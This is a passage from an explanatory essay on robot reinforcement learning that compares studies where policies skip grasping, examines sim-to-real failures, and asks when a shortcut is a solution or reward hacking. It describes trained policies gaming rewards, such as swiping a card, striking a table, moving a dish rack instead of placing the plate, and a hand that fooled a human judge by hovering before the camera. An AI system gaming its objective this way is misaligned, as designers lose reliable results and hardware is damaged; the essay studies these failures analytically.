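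It is also unclear how new the behaviour was to the policy. The demonstrations contained no pushes, but at a temperature of 1.6, a missed grasp might have knocked the can toward the pot and counted as a success. Reinforcement learning could then have made such accidents more common. This would fit with reinforcement learning failing when the base policy never succeeded.

Later work supports the idea that reinforcement learning brings out rare behaviour. In *Many Ways to Succeed*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied two VLAs, π0 and π0.5, on ManiSkill tasks. Using a similarity measure that ignores differences in speed, they found that the robot's attempts became more alike overall as reinforcement learning progressed, but the successful ones became more varied. The success rate rose from 41% to 75% for π0 and from 52% to 77% for π0.5.

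They also gave π0 up to 256 attempts from each of 32 starting situations, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained policy was far more likely to succeed within a few attempts, but the gap narrowed when both policies had many. The trained policy also reached a wide range of the base policy's successful behaviours in fewer attempts. This suggests that the base policy could already take many successful routes and that training made them common. The same could be true of pushing the can, though the experiment didn't test it.

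*SimpleVLA-RL* permits different routes, but *Many Ways to Succeed* goes further and pays for them. Its method, DRIVE, compares attempts from the same starting situation and adds a bonus to the successful ones. The bonus for an attempt of length L is

α × γᴸ × d,

where α sets the size of the bonus, γ is the discount factor and d runs from 0 for the most typical success to 1 for the most unusual. Failed attempts get no bonus, however unusual they are. If most successful attempts at the block task were grasps and one was a slide, the slide would probably earn the largest bonus. If the policy later came to slide nearly every time, a grasp would earn more.

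The paper presents this bonus as potential-based shaping and includes a theorem that it doesn't change which policies are optimal. That conclusion is doubtful for episodes that end. As the earlier calculation showed, the guarantee requires the final state to have zero potential, but DRIVE leaves a positive potential there for unusual successes. DRIVE can therefore favour an uncommon route over a slightly more reliable one. For example, with α at 0.1 and the discount ignored, a rare slide that always earned the full bonus could succeed only 92% as often as a typical grasp and still have a higher expected return.

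The bonus improved success rates. In simulation, under conditions that differed from training, average success rose from 48.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 53.4% for π0, and from 71.1% to 73.1% for π0.5. On a real two-armed robot, it rose from 64.1% to 73.3% across two tasks. The paper's rationale for variety is that a second method may still work when conditions rule out the first. But its measure of variety also counts grasping from a different side, so these gains are not evidence that skipping stages in particular helps.

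### One reward for a drawer and a table leg

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, the demonstrations gave the policy a strong initial preference for grasping. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) started without demonstrations and used one reward for every task. Their tasks included inserting a peg into a hole, screwing a leg into a table and inserting a drawer into its cabinet.

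The reward at each step is

r = success + closeness of the object to its goal + closeness of the gripper to the object − penalties.

Success adds 1 to the reward, and each of the two closeness terms adds at most 0.1. The object's closeness to its goal depends on both position and orientation. The penalties discourage large or jerky movements and unsafe states. No term tests for a grasp or a lift, so the robot earns the same reward for pushing an object as for carrying it if the progress toward the goal is the same, apart from small differences in the gripper's distance and the penalties.

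Such a reward would normally make the robot's search difficult, because random movements rarely screw in a table leg. The method, called OmniReset, makes the search easier by starting training episodes in many different situations. The user specifies the object, its goal and the robot's workspace, and a program generates four kinds of starting state.

| Starting state | Object | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
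| Reaching | On the table | Anywhere in the workspace |
| Near the object | On the table | Close to a possible grasp point, open or closed |
| Stable grasp | In the air | Holding the object |
| Near the goal | At the goal or slightly displaced from it | At or near the object |

These four kinds resemble the stages of a pick-and-place task, but the method imposes no order on them. The policy can go from reaching to the goal without passing through a stable grasp, and it gets no extra reward if it does pass through one. Training samples from all four kinds from the beginning. In practice, the policy first learned to finish the task from states near the goal, then gradually from states farther away.

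The routes depended on the task. The trained drawer policy flipped the drawer, repeatedly if necessary, and then pushed it into the cabinet without taking a stable grasp. Its training had also included states in which the gripper already held the drawer, so a lack of experience with grasping does not explain the pushing. The table-leg policy picked up the leg, pressed it against the table to get a better grip and twisted it into the hole.

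The same reward can lead to pushing in one task and grasping in another, probably because the tasks differ physically. A drawer can slide into a cabinet once it is the right way up, and its size may make it awkward to hold. A leg has to turn while staying aligned with its hole, which is hard to do by pushing.

Yin and colleagues also found that policies trained with different random seeds could behave very differently. Some peg policies dropped the peg above the hole and caught it again to change its orientation. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing, and it tended to fail on the real robot. To choose a policy for hardware, the researchers added noise to the actions in simulation and kept the policy that still succeeded most often, which favoured routes that tolerate errors.

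OmniReset also did better in simulation than three methods that received 100 successful demonstrations, especially when the objects could start in a wide range of positions. This advantage may not have come from the freedom to skip the grasp, because the competing methods also started their training episodes from a narrower range of states. Yin and colleagues attribute OmniReset's success mainly to the variety of starting states.

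### What happened on the real robot

The policies that learned these behaviours received the exact positions of the objects from the simulator. For the real robot, Yin and colleagues trained a second policy to imitate the first from camera images, using 80,000 simulated attempts. They then ran the second policy on a real arm with a two-fingered gripper, without further training.

| Success rate | Peg | Table leg | Drawer |
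|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, simulation | 95.0% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Camera policy, simulation | 55.5% | 43.7% | 84.0% |
| Camera policy, real robot | 85.4% | 56.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera policy, real robot, first try | 22.0% | 43.6% | 5.8% |

The drawer policy performed almost as well after it switched to camera images, but it succeeded in only 8 of 52 real-world trials. The peg policy succeeded in 35 of 41 and the leg policy in 31 of 55.

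The peg and leg policies did better on the real robot than in simulation, probably in part because the real trials gave them many chances to recover. Yin and colleagues counted a trial as a failure only if a person had to intervene, such as when the robot was stuck or took far too long. If the arm stopped moving for two seconds, a separate program opened the gripper so the robot could try again. They also excluded peg and leg trials in which the robot pulled the fixed part of the assembly loose. The stricter first-try results show how much the peg policy in particular relied on retrying. The drawer policy did poorly even with these allowances.

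The drawer task may have failed because the robot never grasped the drawer. A gripper that holds an object controls its motion directly, while a flip depends on friction, timing and the exact point of contact. Yin and colleagues' diagnosis partly supports this explanation. After they calibrated the simulated arm to match the real one, its joints still differed from the real motion by nearly 2 degrees on average. That was accurate enough for the peg task, but they say such small errors can ruin a movement like flipping the drawer.

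However, the three tasks differ in more than whether the robot grasps. The drawer involved larger forces, so the researchers braced its cabinet with an L-shaped bracket. A lip on the drawer also put it at the wrong height, so they raised the work surface with layered mats. Either problem could hinder a robot that carried the drawer to the cabinet, and the results don't separate failed flips from failed insertions.

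Grasping didn't guarantee easy transfer to hardware either. Some peg policies used the gripper to drop and catch the peg, and others used it to turn the peg by pressing it against the back of the hole. Yin and colleagues found both methods unreliable on hardware. The leg policy grasped the leg and still failed in 24 of 55 trials. The common difficulty seems to be fragile contact, which can occur with or without a grasp.

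A policy trained only on 100 real demonstrations succeeded about 2% of the time on all three tasks, too rarely to be a useful comparison. To find out how much the missing grasp mattered, researchers would have to train a second policy that grasps and carries the drawer, and test both drawer policies with the same cabinet, bracket and mats.

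## Do shortcuts learned in simulation work on real robots?

OmniReset's drawer policy worked in simulation but mostly failed on the real arm, which suggests that skipping the grasp makes a policy fragile. Basic mechanics partly supports this idea, but also shows that some ways of moving an object without grasping it are much more fragile than others.

### Holding, pushing and striking

Suppose the block on the table has a mass of 200 grams. Two fingers that each press on it with force N can hold it up if

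2μN ≥ mg,

where μ is the coefficient of friction between the fingers and the block, m is the block's mass and g is 9.81 m/s². With μ = 0.5, each finger has to press with about 2 newtons, and with μ = 0.25, about 4. A gripper that presses with 20 newtons holds the block either way, so the simulator can be wrong about friction by a factor of two without changing the outcome. As long as the grip holds, the block moves with the hand, and the robot always knows where its hand is.

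Now suppose the robot strikes the block and lets it slide into the region. A block that leaves the finger at speed v travels

d = v² / (2μg),

where μ is now the friction between the block and the table. At 1 m/s, it slides 17 cm if μ is 0.3 and 25 cm if μ is 0.2. A policy that learned its strike with the first value would overshoot by about 8 cm on a table with the second, and it couldn't correct the error while the block was sliding. An error in the block's mass matters too, because the same blow gives a heavier block less speed.

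A slow push is much less sensitive to simulator errors. At 5 cm/s, the block slides less than a millimetre after the finger stops, with either value of μ. The block may turn if the finger pushes off centre, and the simulator may predict this badly, but a policy that can see the turn can move the finger to compensate. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that the main danger is losing control of the object, which the robot does when it strikes the block but mostly avoids when it pushes slowly.

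Some hardware results are consistent with this. In *VOFA* (2026), a humanoid learned in simulation to push a large cardboard box to a goal. The real robot pushed a 17 kg load, more than half its own weight, although its training had not included objects that heavy.

Simulators do get the relevant quantities wrong. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) found that every policy it tested did better in simulation than on a real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put an object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The paper largely attributes the low real success rates on bin tasks to the real plastic bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. Feng, Leung and colleagues (2026) write in *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* that small errors in friction, geometry or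 the softness of surfaces compound quickly when a task depends on sustained contact.

### Grasps that work only in simulation

A simulator can also make grasping far too easy by setting friction too high. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), which builds on OmniReset, reports that OmniReset's simulated gripper pads had a friction coefficient of 100. By the formula above, two such fingers could hold the 200-gram block by pressing with 0.01 newtons each, roughly the weight of a paper clip. Objects stayed frozen between the pads even in physically implausible grasps, which the paper calls a significant source of the gap between simulation and reality. If the drawer policy used the same pads to flip the drawer, the flip may have relied on friction that the real gripper didn't have.

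Lowering the friction is the obvious remedy, but it makes learning harder. The researchers tried friction coefficients of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on a rod-insertion task, and training was stable only at 2. They used that value to train policies for three assembly tasks, with a reward for success and small penalties for behavior such as abrupt movements. The policies that ran on the real arm used camera images.

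| Task | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Screw a nut onto a bolt | 89.1% | 37.5% (18 of 48) |
| Insert a rod into a hole | 93.4% | 61% (30 of 49) |
| Fit a gear onto a shaft | 96.4% | 94% (47 of 50) |

Some moves that did not rely on a firm grasp worked on the real robot, such as flipping the nut and pushing the gear against its shaft to turn it. But one nut policy repeatedly dropped the nut onto the bolt, flipping it each time, instead of seating it. The researchers suspect the reward caused this by accepting only one side of the nut as the top, even though the nut is symmetric. After they removed this requirement and adjusted the scale of the arm's movements, the policy completed the task. The real task board's polished acrylic was also too slippery for policies that turned parts by pressing them against it, so the researchers covered it with tape.

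They observe that policies which grasp cleanly and insert directly generally transfer better than policies that exploit simulated contact. They give no success rates for this comparison, so the claim rests on their experience of watching many policies fail, which is useful evidence but not a measurement.

In *Closing the Reality Gap*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with five-fingered hands. They write that a simulated hand learning to pick objects up from a table often develops unnatural grasps that fail on hardware. An earlier and longer version of the study, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), mentions unrealistic friction as a typical cause and precarious two-finger pinches as a typical result. The researchers instead fixed the hand with its palm up and dropped objects into it, so the policy learned to catch and hold an object without first reaching for it or touching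 it on a table. On the real hand, the policy could adjust its grip force on command and grasp irregular objects not seen in training.

Neither version compares catching with tabletop training on hardware. The earlier version does compare rewards for grip. When the reward covered both fingertip force and joint torque, contact force ranged from 44.5 to 93.9 as the commanded grip changed. With the torque reward alone, it reached only 47.1. In the clearest hardware comparison, which used a second task of turning a cube in the hand, a policy with full touch sensing averaged 25.1 successful quarter turns in a row, against 1.1 for one without touch. Touch lets the policy respond to the actual contact, which may differ from what it learned with in simulation.

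Even simple grasps can depend on how well the robot senses force. In *Simple Torque-Observation Alignment for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Grasping with a Direct-Drive Gripper* (2026), a gripper detected contact from changes in its motor torque and succeeded in every real test on familiar objects. Its success rate was 62.2% without added noise during training, and 26.7% when the policy used absolute torque instead of the change in torque.

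Grasps also differ in how well they transfer. *HANDFUL* (2026) tested nine grasping policies that all did well in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The paper suggests that grasps with more stable contact transfer better. Feng and colleagues compared two methods for teaching a robot hand to pick up and turn a screwdriver. Both succeeded in 99.7% of simulated attempts, but on the real hand their own method succeeded in ten of ten trials and the other, DexMachina, in two of ten. They suggest that DexMachina's policies exploited simulation artifacts and ended up with unstable grasps. On a scissors task with a different hand, their own method succeeded in 98.7% of simulated attempts but in none of ten real trials, probably because of that hand's motors and an inaccurate model of the scissors.

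### Training with and without limits

These comparisons involve different tasks, robots and methods. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) provide a more controlled comparison in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*. They took policies learned from real demonstrations, improved them in simulation in several ways, and tested the results on a real arm with a four-fingered hand. The eight tasks were grasping a bottle, grasping a cup, pinching a cube, screwing in a light bulb, placing a plate in a dish rack, picking a credit card up from a shelf, pouring a ball from one cup into another and pushing a ball into a goal.

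The reward was almost entirely for success, with small penalties for fast or jerky movements. The dish-rack task also gave a small reward for returning the arm to its starting position afterwards. No term rewarded grasping as a separate stage. The methods differed mainly in how far they let the robot depart from its base policy.

FPO, the unconstrained method, changes the base policy in whatever way increases the simulated reward. RialTo and Residual-RL keep the new policy close to the base policy. RialTo penalizes departures from demonstrated actions, and Residual-RL adds a small learned correction to the base policy's action.

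The paper's own method, SCORE, leaves the base policy unchanged and trains a second policy to choose the base policy's random input, called noise. The base policy turns this noise into an action, and different noise can give a different action in the same situation. In the strict version, SCORE-DSRL, the robot can take only actions that the base policy could already produce. The main version adds a small correction to each action, so the robot can depart slightly from what the base policy could produce.

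Staying close to the base policy and staying within its possible actions are different requirements. Suppose a base policy pinches a card correctly in one attempt out of ten and fumbles in the other nine. A policy that always pinches is very different from the base policy in how often it does each thing, so a method that keeps the two close would resist the change. SCORE allows it, because the base policy already produces the pinch. In the paper's notation, the first kind of method requires

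D(π, π_base) < ε,

where D measures the difference between the two policies and ε is the largest difference allowed. SCORE requires

supp(π) ⊆ supp(π_base),

where supp, the support, is the set of actions that a policy can produce in a given situation.

| Method | Average success, simulation | Average success, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RialTo | 62.4% | 26.9% |
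| Residual-RL | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE-DSRL | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE | 76.2% | 89.9% |

The simulated tests varied the objects' positions and physical properties more widely than the real ones, which explains why the base policy did so badly in simulation and why SCORE did better on the real robot. The real tests were easier for FPO too, yet its success rate was 44 points lower on the real robot than in simulation, and less than half the base policy's.

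FPO's averages include two tasks, the dish rack and pouring, in which it never succeeded even in simulation. On the other six tasks, it averaged 82.4% in simulation and 23.8% on the real robot, where the base policy averaged 40.3%. FPO therefore still did worse than the base policy on the real robot on average, although it did slightly better at pinching the cube and pushing the ball.

The comparison between SCORE and Residual-RL is especially informative because they differ only in the choice of noise, which Residual-RL lacks. The correction alone raised the base policy's real success rate from 37.8% to 59.5%, the choice of noise alone raised it to 79.2%, and the two together raised it to 89.9%. RialTo's results are harder to interpret because, like OmniReset, it trains a second policy to imitate the first, and some of its losses may come from this extra step. Each method also had only 8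 to 24 real trials per task.

### The shortcuts that failed

The results for individual tasks show what FPO's extra freedom led to.

| Task | Base, real | FPO, simulation | FPO, real | SCORE, simulation | SCORE, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up credit card | 10% | 68.1% | 0% | 82.2% | 80% |
| Push ball into goal | 13.3% | 91.1% | 20% | 50.4% | 60% |
| Screw in light bulb | 50% | 99.8% | 37.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
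| Grasp bottle | 91.7% | 83.8% | 50% | 96.7% | 100% |

In the card task, the demonstrations showed the hand using contact with the shelf to grasp the card. FPO learned to swipe the card off the shelf instead, which Yu and colleagues attribute to differences between simulated and real contact. The success condition required the card to rise 18 cm above its starting height, and the paper doesn't explain how a swipe met this condition in simulation. The hand may have caught the card after swiping it. On the real robot, the policy failed in all ten trials.

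In the ball task, FPO learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that worked only with the simulator's contact physics. It succeeded in 3 of 15 real trials, one more than the base policy. SCORE succeeded in 9 of 15. It didn't grasp the ball either, but it used the kind of push shown in the demonstrations, which people had carried out with the real hand. In simulation, FPO had succeeded 91.1% of the time and SCORE 50.4%, so a designer choosing by simulated success would have picked FPO.

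Unconstrained training also worsened behaviour that involved no shortcut. With the light bulb, FPO twisted so forcefully that it pulled the stand off the table. With the bottle, the hand's middle finger turned inward and made the grasp less stable. Success on the real robot fell from 22 of 24 trials to 12. A gate that required a grasp would probably not have prevented this, since the hand was already grasping the bottle.

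Keeping the policy close to the demonstrations didn't reliably prevent shortcuts. In the dish-rack task, RialTo learned to meet the success condition by moving the rack instead of putting the plate into it. It succeeded in 67.5% of simulated attempts and none of the 20 real ones. In the ball task, it dragged the hand's fingers along the table and damaged the little finger. When Yu and colleagues varied the strength of RialTo's penalty on the cube task, a weak penalty allowed a dangerous strategy and a very strong one preserved the base policy's mistakes. The best setting in between reached 60% success on the real robot, compared with 30% for the base policy and 100% for SCORE.

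### Routes that are missing from the data

SCORE's limit also rules out good routes if the base policy can't produce them. Yu and colleagues tested this with a carrot, which the hand had to pinch. The policy that SCORE had trained on the bottle succeeded on the carrot 22% of the time. When they used SCORE to train the bottle base policy again, this time with a carrot in the simulator, real success rose to 67%. That base policy sometimes pinched the bottle by its neck, so training could make pinching more common. A base policy trained on cup grasps didn't pinch this way, and SCORE couldn't teach it to pick up the carrot.

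Demonstrations that include retries can be useful even if they don't improve the base policy. For the cube task, adding 40 demonstrations in which the hand missed or dropped the cube and tried again left the base policy's success rate unchanged. But SCORE reached 100% success starting from this base policy, compared with 40% starting from one trained on the same number of demonstrations without retries.

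The limit applies to single actions, so SCORE can still combine familiar actions into a sequence that nobody demonstrated for the task. When Yu and colleagues trained one base policy on the cube, bottle and card tasks together, SCORE learned to use a sliding motion from the card task to recover cubes outside their usual area. With cubes placed over a wider area, this policy succeeded in 95% of real trials, compared with 55% for a policy trained on the cube task alone. Under the same limit, the policy from *SimpleVLA-RL* that learned to push cans could have done so only if its base policy sometimes produced suitable movements.

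SCORE's theoretical argument also assumes that the simulator ranks policies correctly, provided their behaviour is possible in the real world. The evidence for this is mixed. *SO-101 Bench* found that comparisons between policies carried over to the real robot, even though the simulated success rates were too high. In *HANDFUL*, however, simulation results poorly predicted which of the nine grasping policies would do well on hardware.

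### Rewarding the contacts of a real demonstration

Another approach puts the real contacts into the reward. In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) recorded one demonstration of a robot putting a 40 mm block into a 42 mm hole. They replayed the robot's movements in simulation and adjusted the shapes of the simulated objects until the block moved more like the real one. This reduced the average error in the block's position during insertion from 13.1 to 9.1 mm.

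The replay also showed which surfaces touched and when. Kim and colleagues used these contacts to divide the task into three stages, in which the gripper touches the block, the block touches the box around the hole, and the block touches the hole's inner wall. In each stage, the reward increases as the surfaces that should touch get closer. The reward is more specific than an ordinary grasp indicator because it depends on where contact occurs.

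They tested this reward and the adjusted shapes separately, with 20 real trials for each combination.

| Simulated shapes | Contact reward | Hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted to the demonstration | 80% | 50% |
| Not adjusted | 20% | 30% |

The contact reward did better than the hand-designed one only when the simulated shapes were accurate. When they were inaccurate, it did worse by only two trials. Rewarding the right sequence of contacts helps little if the simulator puts those contacts in the wrong place. The difference between 80% and 50% is only six trials, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

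All four versions used the same policy to pick up the block and align it with the hole, and differed only in how the robot learned to insert it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether rewarding the contacts stops a robot from skipping a grasp.

### A test that is still missing

None of these studies trains a robot on the same task with and without a grasp gate and then compares the two policies on hardware. No published test of this kind has been found, though one may exist.

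The block task would suit such a test. Researchers could train two groups of policies to move the block to the region, with a grasp gate in only one group's reward and everything else the same. They would need several policies in each group because OmniReset's results varied with the random seed. They would also have to record how each policy moved the block, so that an ungated policy that happened to grasp it wouldn't be counted as evidence about sliding.

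The test would also need more trials than most of these studies ran. To detect a difference between real success rates of 80% and 60% with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 80 trials in each condition, and more to account for differences between seeds. They should also vary the table's friction and the block's mass because, judging from the mechanics, a slow push could do nearly as well as a grasp, while a strike would probably fail much more often.

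## When is a skipped stage a solution, and when is it an exploit?

A hardware test can show how often a slide works, but a designer might still object to a slide that works every time. Krakovna and colleagues, who call exploits "specification gaming", attribute good and bad surprises to the same ability to find unexpected ways of earning reward. This ability can produce a flipped Lego block when the specification is faulty, but when the specification is correct it can produce something like the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol.

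They add that the verdict depends on what people want from the robot. Someone developing learning algorithms wants to know whether an algorithm can achieve its objective, so finding a loophole is a good sign, while someone who wants stacked blocks sees the same loophole as a failure. This may help explain why pushcut was received more favorably than the swiped card. Li and colleagues were mainly testing a training method on simulated benchmarks, but Yu and colleagues wanted policies for a real arm.

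The essay also warns that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. So a reward that has always produced careful carrying could start to produce sliding when the designer changes only the learning algorithm.

### The cost of dragging

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. They distinguish the proxy reward, which the robot is trained on, from the true reward, which would capture everything the designer cares about. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

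J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected return. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

For the block on the table, let π be carrying and π′ be sliding. Under the sparse reward, carrying returns 4.48 and sliding returns 6.05. Suppose that dragging also has a cost the designer never put into the reward, such as scratches on the table, and that this cost takes c off the true return. The two rewards then rank the routes in opposite orders if

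6.05 − c < 4.48, or c > 1.57.

The slide is an exploit if the discounted harm from the scratches exceeds 1.57 and a solution if it is lower, even though the robot's motion is the same. Harm at step 50 counts for about 61% of its full value, so the threshold corresponds to a one-time harm of 2.6, compared with a reward of 10 for placing the block. For the slide to be an exploit, the designer would therefore have to mind the scratches more than about a quarter as much as they value the placed block, which is plausible for a polished dining table but not for an old workbench.

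The slide leads only because it is faster, and with a discount factor of 0.999 its lead shrinks to 0.28. A designer who doesn't care about speed should prefer carrying if sliding has any drawback.

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show when a reward can safely leave something out. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If it counts only the attic, the robot gets more proxy reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner ends up with one clean room instead of two. Roughly, omissions are harmless if together they matter less than any single thing the reward includes.

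The definition is stricter than a comparison of two routes suggests. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy in the same order or one of them ranks all policies equally. In the block example, suppose the true reward subtracts 0.5 for dragging, so that a reliable slide is still a solution. A sloppy slide always drags the block but gets it into the region only 78% of the time. Its proxy return of 0.78 × 6.05 = 4.72 beats carrying, but its true return of 4.22 does not. Even a small unstated penalty therefore leaves some policy that the proxy wrongly ranks above another.

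By this standard, almost any reward for a narrow task is hackable when judged against everything its owner values. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable reward doesn't necessarily lead to hacking. One relaxation they suggest is to ignore reversals in which the true returns differ by less than a chosen threshold. The sloppy slide loses only 0.26, so a designer could disregard it by setting the threshold above that.

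*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) later defined reward hacking for proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy, the one that training started from. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

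Under this definition, pushing the can is probably not reward hacking. Suppose that the 61.2% of attempts that succeeded after training were all pushes, that the 28.1% that succeeded before it were all grasps and that failures cost nothing. If each push has an unstated cost equal to a fraction k of the value of a success, the trained policy is worse than the base policy only if

0.612 × (1 − k) < 0.281, or k > 0.54.

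But a weak base policy is easy to outperform. The policy that struck the table did slightly better on the real robot than its base policy, so the strike isn't reward hacking either if success is the only measure. It is reward hacking only if the true reward also includes the risk to the hand and the table.

Both definitions therefore require a numerical value for everything the designer left out. Designers rarely have one, but they can ask five simpler questions about a shortcut.

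### Is the final state what the designer wanted?

Sometimes the final state is enough to identify an exploit. In RialTo, a policy met the coded condition of the dish-rack task by moving the rack, but the plate did not end up in it, so the policy had failed the task.

A final state can also look right when it isn't. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot hand trained from human feedback to grasp an object. It hovered between the camera and the object, which made the person judging it think it had grasped the object.

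A coded test can be just as easy to satisfy. In the ball task, Yu and colleagues' success condition requires the ball to be inside a box 14 cm long, 6 cm wide and 7 cm high. A ball trapped there by the hand passes, as does one that has rolled in and come to rest. If the designer wants the ball to stay in the goal after the hand leaves, the test needs to keep running until the hand has left.

### Was the skipped stage a hint or a requirement?

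By this test, pushing the can appears to be a solution. Li and colleagues describe the objective as getting the can to a position next to the pot, which doesn't require the can to leave the table. The grasp in the demonstrations therefore looks like a hint, and skipping it is acceptable. In *Into My Arms*, by contrast, holding the person was a requirement, so a robot that threw the body to the goal had exploited the reward.

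The question is misleading when there is no stage to skip. The ball task was always meant to involve pushing, and all 170 demonstrations included it. A designer who checked only for missing stages would find nothing wrong with a policy that struck the table and trapped the ball. One simulated task in OmniReset also requires pushing, because the robot has to turn a block by moving it against a wall. In such tasks, the designer has to judge how the robot pushes.

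### Does the route work under real physics?

Swiping the card clearly fails this test, because the designers wanted a real robot that could pick up cards and the swipe never worked on hardware. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so a simulator error is a specification error. Their example is a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to a wrong assumption about the physics, which the robot could exploit.

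Designers can correct some of these assumptions before training. Yin and colleagues linked the joints of their simulated gripper rigidly. With loose joints, the gripper would have behaved like a spring, and the policy could have exploited bending that the real gripper doesn't allow. They also halved the range of the simulated wrist joints so the policy couldn't learn extreme rotations that might trigger a safety stop on the real arm.

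The definition by Skalse and colleagues doesn't directly cover these cases, because it compares two rewards in one environment. Yu and colleagues assume the same reward in simulation and reality, with only the physics differing. But the same kind of reversal can occur:

J_sim(π) < J_sim(π′) and J_real(π) > J_real(π′).

The ball task is an example if we use success rates as a proxy for returns. FPO, which struck the table, outperformed SCORE in simulation but did worse on the real robot.

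A route can transfer poorly without being an exploit. Yin and colleagues partly blame the drawer policy's failures on small errors in controlling the arm. If better calibration made the flip reliable, the same route would become a good solution without any change in what the designers wanted.

A route can also reach the target every time on a real robot and still be wrong. For example, a robot that drags a full cup to the right place may spill some of the drink each time.

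### Does the route cause damage or side effects?

A route that reaches the goal can still be unacceptable if it causes damage. Yu and colleagues call the table strike unsafe for real hardware, which would be a good reason to reject it even if it always succeeded. RialTo's policy for the same task damaged a finger, and the reward had no term for force on the fingers or the table.

The success condition can miss damage too. For the light bulb, it required more than one full turn in total but didn't check the stand, which FPO's policy pulled off the table. OmniReset's reward penalizes unsafe or invalid robot states with a weight of 100, compared with 1 for success. This penalty protects the robot, but a robot in a safe state can still scratch a drawer.

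Designers can easily mistake ordinary contact for damage. The demonstrated card grasp relied on the shelf, and OmniReset's table-leg policy improved its grip by pressing the leg against the table. A designer who treated all contact with the surroundings as a side effect would reject both grasps, although neither skips a stage. Whether contact counts as damage depends on how hard it is and what it does to the surfaces involved.

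### Does the route still work if the task changes?

A designer could put the block's goal region on a 2 cm platform or lay a ruler across the path. A robot that carries the block 4 cm above the table would clear either one, but a sliding block would stop at the edge. A team that wanted one policy for the first two levels of the Real Robot Challenge would also have to reject pushing, because the second level's goal was in the air.

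But a route isn't an exploit in an easier task just because it fails at a harder one, and the challenge's organizers explicitly allowed pushing at the first level. If the block's goal will always be on an empty table, the designer doesn't need a route that clears a platform.

A change to the task can also make a policy fail for reasons unrelated to its route. When Yu and colleagues added extra cubes to the bottle-grasping task, the base policy and the policy trained with SCORE both failed, although both had learned to grasp the bottle in the original task. Training with SCORE again with the cubes in the simulator raised success to 56%, but only on one side of the workspace. Yu and colleagues suspect that the base policy couldn't tell the objects apart, though a designer who saw only the failure might have blamed the grasp.

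### Four shortcuts compared

The table applies the five questions to four of the behaviours. "No answer" means that the published evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Question | Pushed can | Swiped card | Pushed drawer | Struck table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final state what the designer wanted? | Yes, in simulation | High enough in simulation; no answer on whether the hand held it | Yes, in simulation | In the goal in simulation; no answer on whether the ball would stay there |
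| Was the skipped stage a hint or a requirement? | Apparently a hint | No answer for the demonstrated grasp | A hint | No stage skipped |
| Does it work under real physics? | No answer | No, 0 of 10 trials | Rarely, 8 of 52 trials | Rarely, 3 of 15 trials |
| Does it cause damage or side effects? | No answer | No answer | No answer | Unsafe for real hardware |
| Does it still work if the task changes? | No answer | No answer | In simulation, from many starting positions; no answer for a raised goal or an obstacle | No answer |

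Swiping the card and striking the table are exploits. On the real robot, the card policy never achieved the result its designers wanted. Striking the table occasionally did, but in a way the designers considered unsafe.

Pushing the drawer is better described as an unreliable solution than as an exploit. Yin and colleagues present it as an example of reinforcement learning finding its own path to the goal, so they evidently accepted a route without a stable grasp. They lacked a version that worked on the real robot.

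Pushing the can is a solution to the simulated task as Li and colleagues describe it, but whether it would be a good way to move a real can is unknown. A tall can might tip over and an open one might spill, but pushing might also work well, since the three questions are still unanswered.

### What if the designer hadn't decided?

One objection to this approach is that designers often don't know what they want until they see the robot do something else. The definition by Skalse and colleagues assumes a true reward that ranks every policy. A designer who has never imagined the robot sliding the block may have no opinion about how bad sliding is, in which case there is no fixed value of c to compare with 1.57. Krakovna and colleagues similarly write that false assumptions are often details that never occurred to the designer.

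This is a serious objection, and pushcut may be an example. Li and colleagues call such solutions "unanticipated yet effective". If they had no view on pushing before they saw it, their approval was a new decision about the task. Such decisions are open to bias because people more readily accept a surprise that raises the success rate than one that lowers it.

Still, designers can decide a lot without foreseeing every route. Yu and colleagues, for example, could know that they wanted a robot hand's fingers intact without imagining the hand striking a table. If designers write down before training which stages are required and what must not happen to the object, the robot and the surroundings, they will have fewer questions to decide after the success rates are known.

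Designers may also have good reasons to change their minds. A designer might approve of the slide and then find that it scratched the table. If the scratches matter enough, the slide was an exploit from the start, even though nobody knew it. But if the designer simply comes to care more about the table, the slide was a solution before and is an exploit now.

### What if the instruction was "pick up"?

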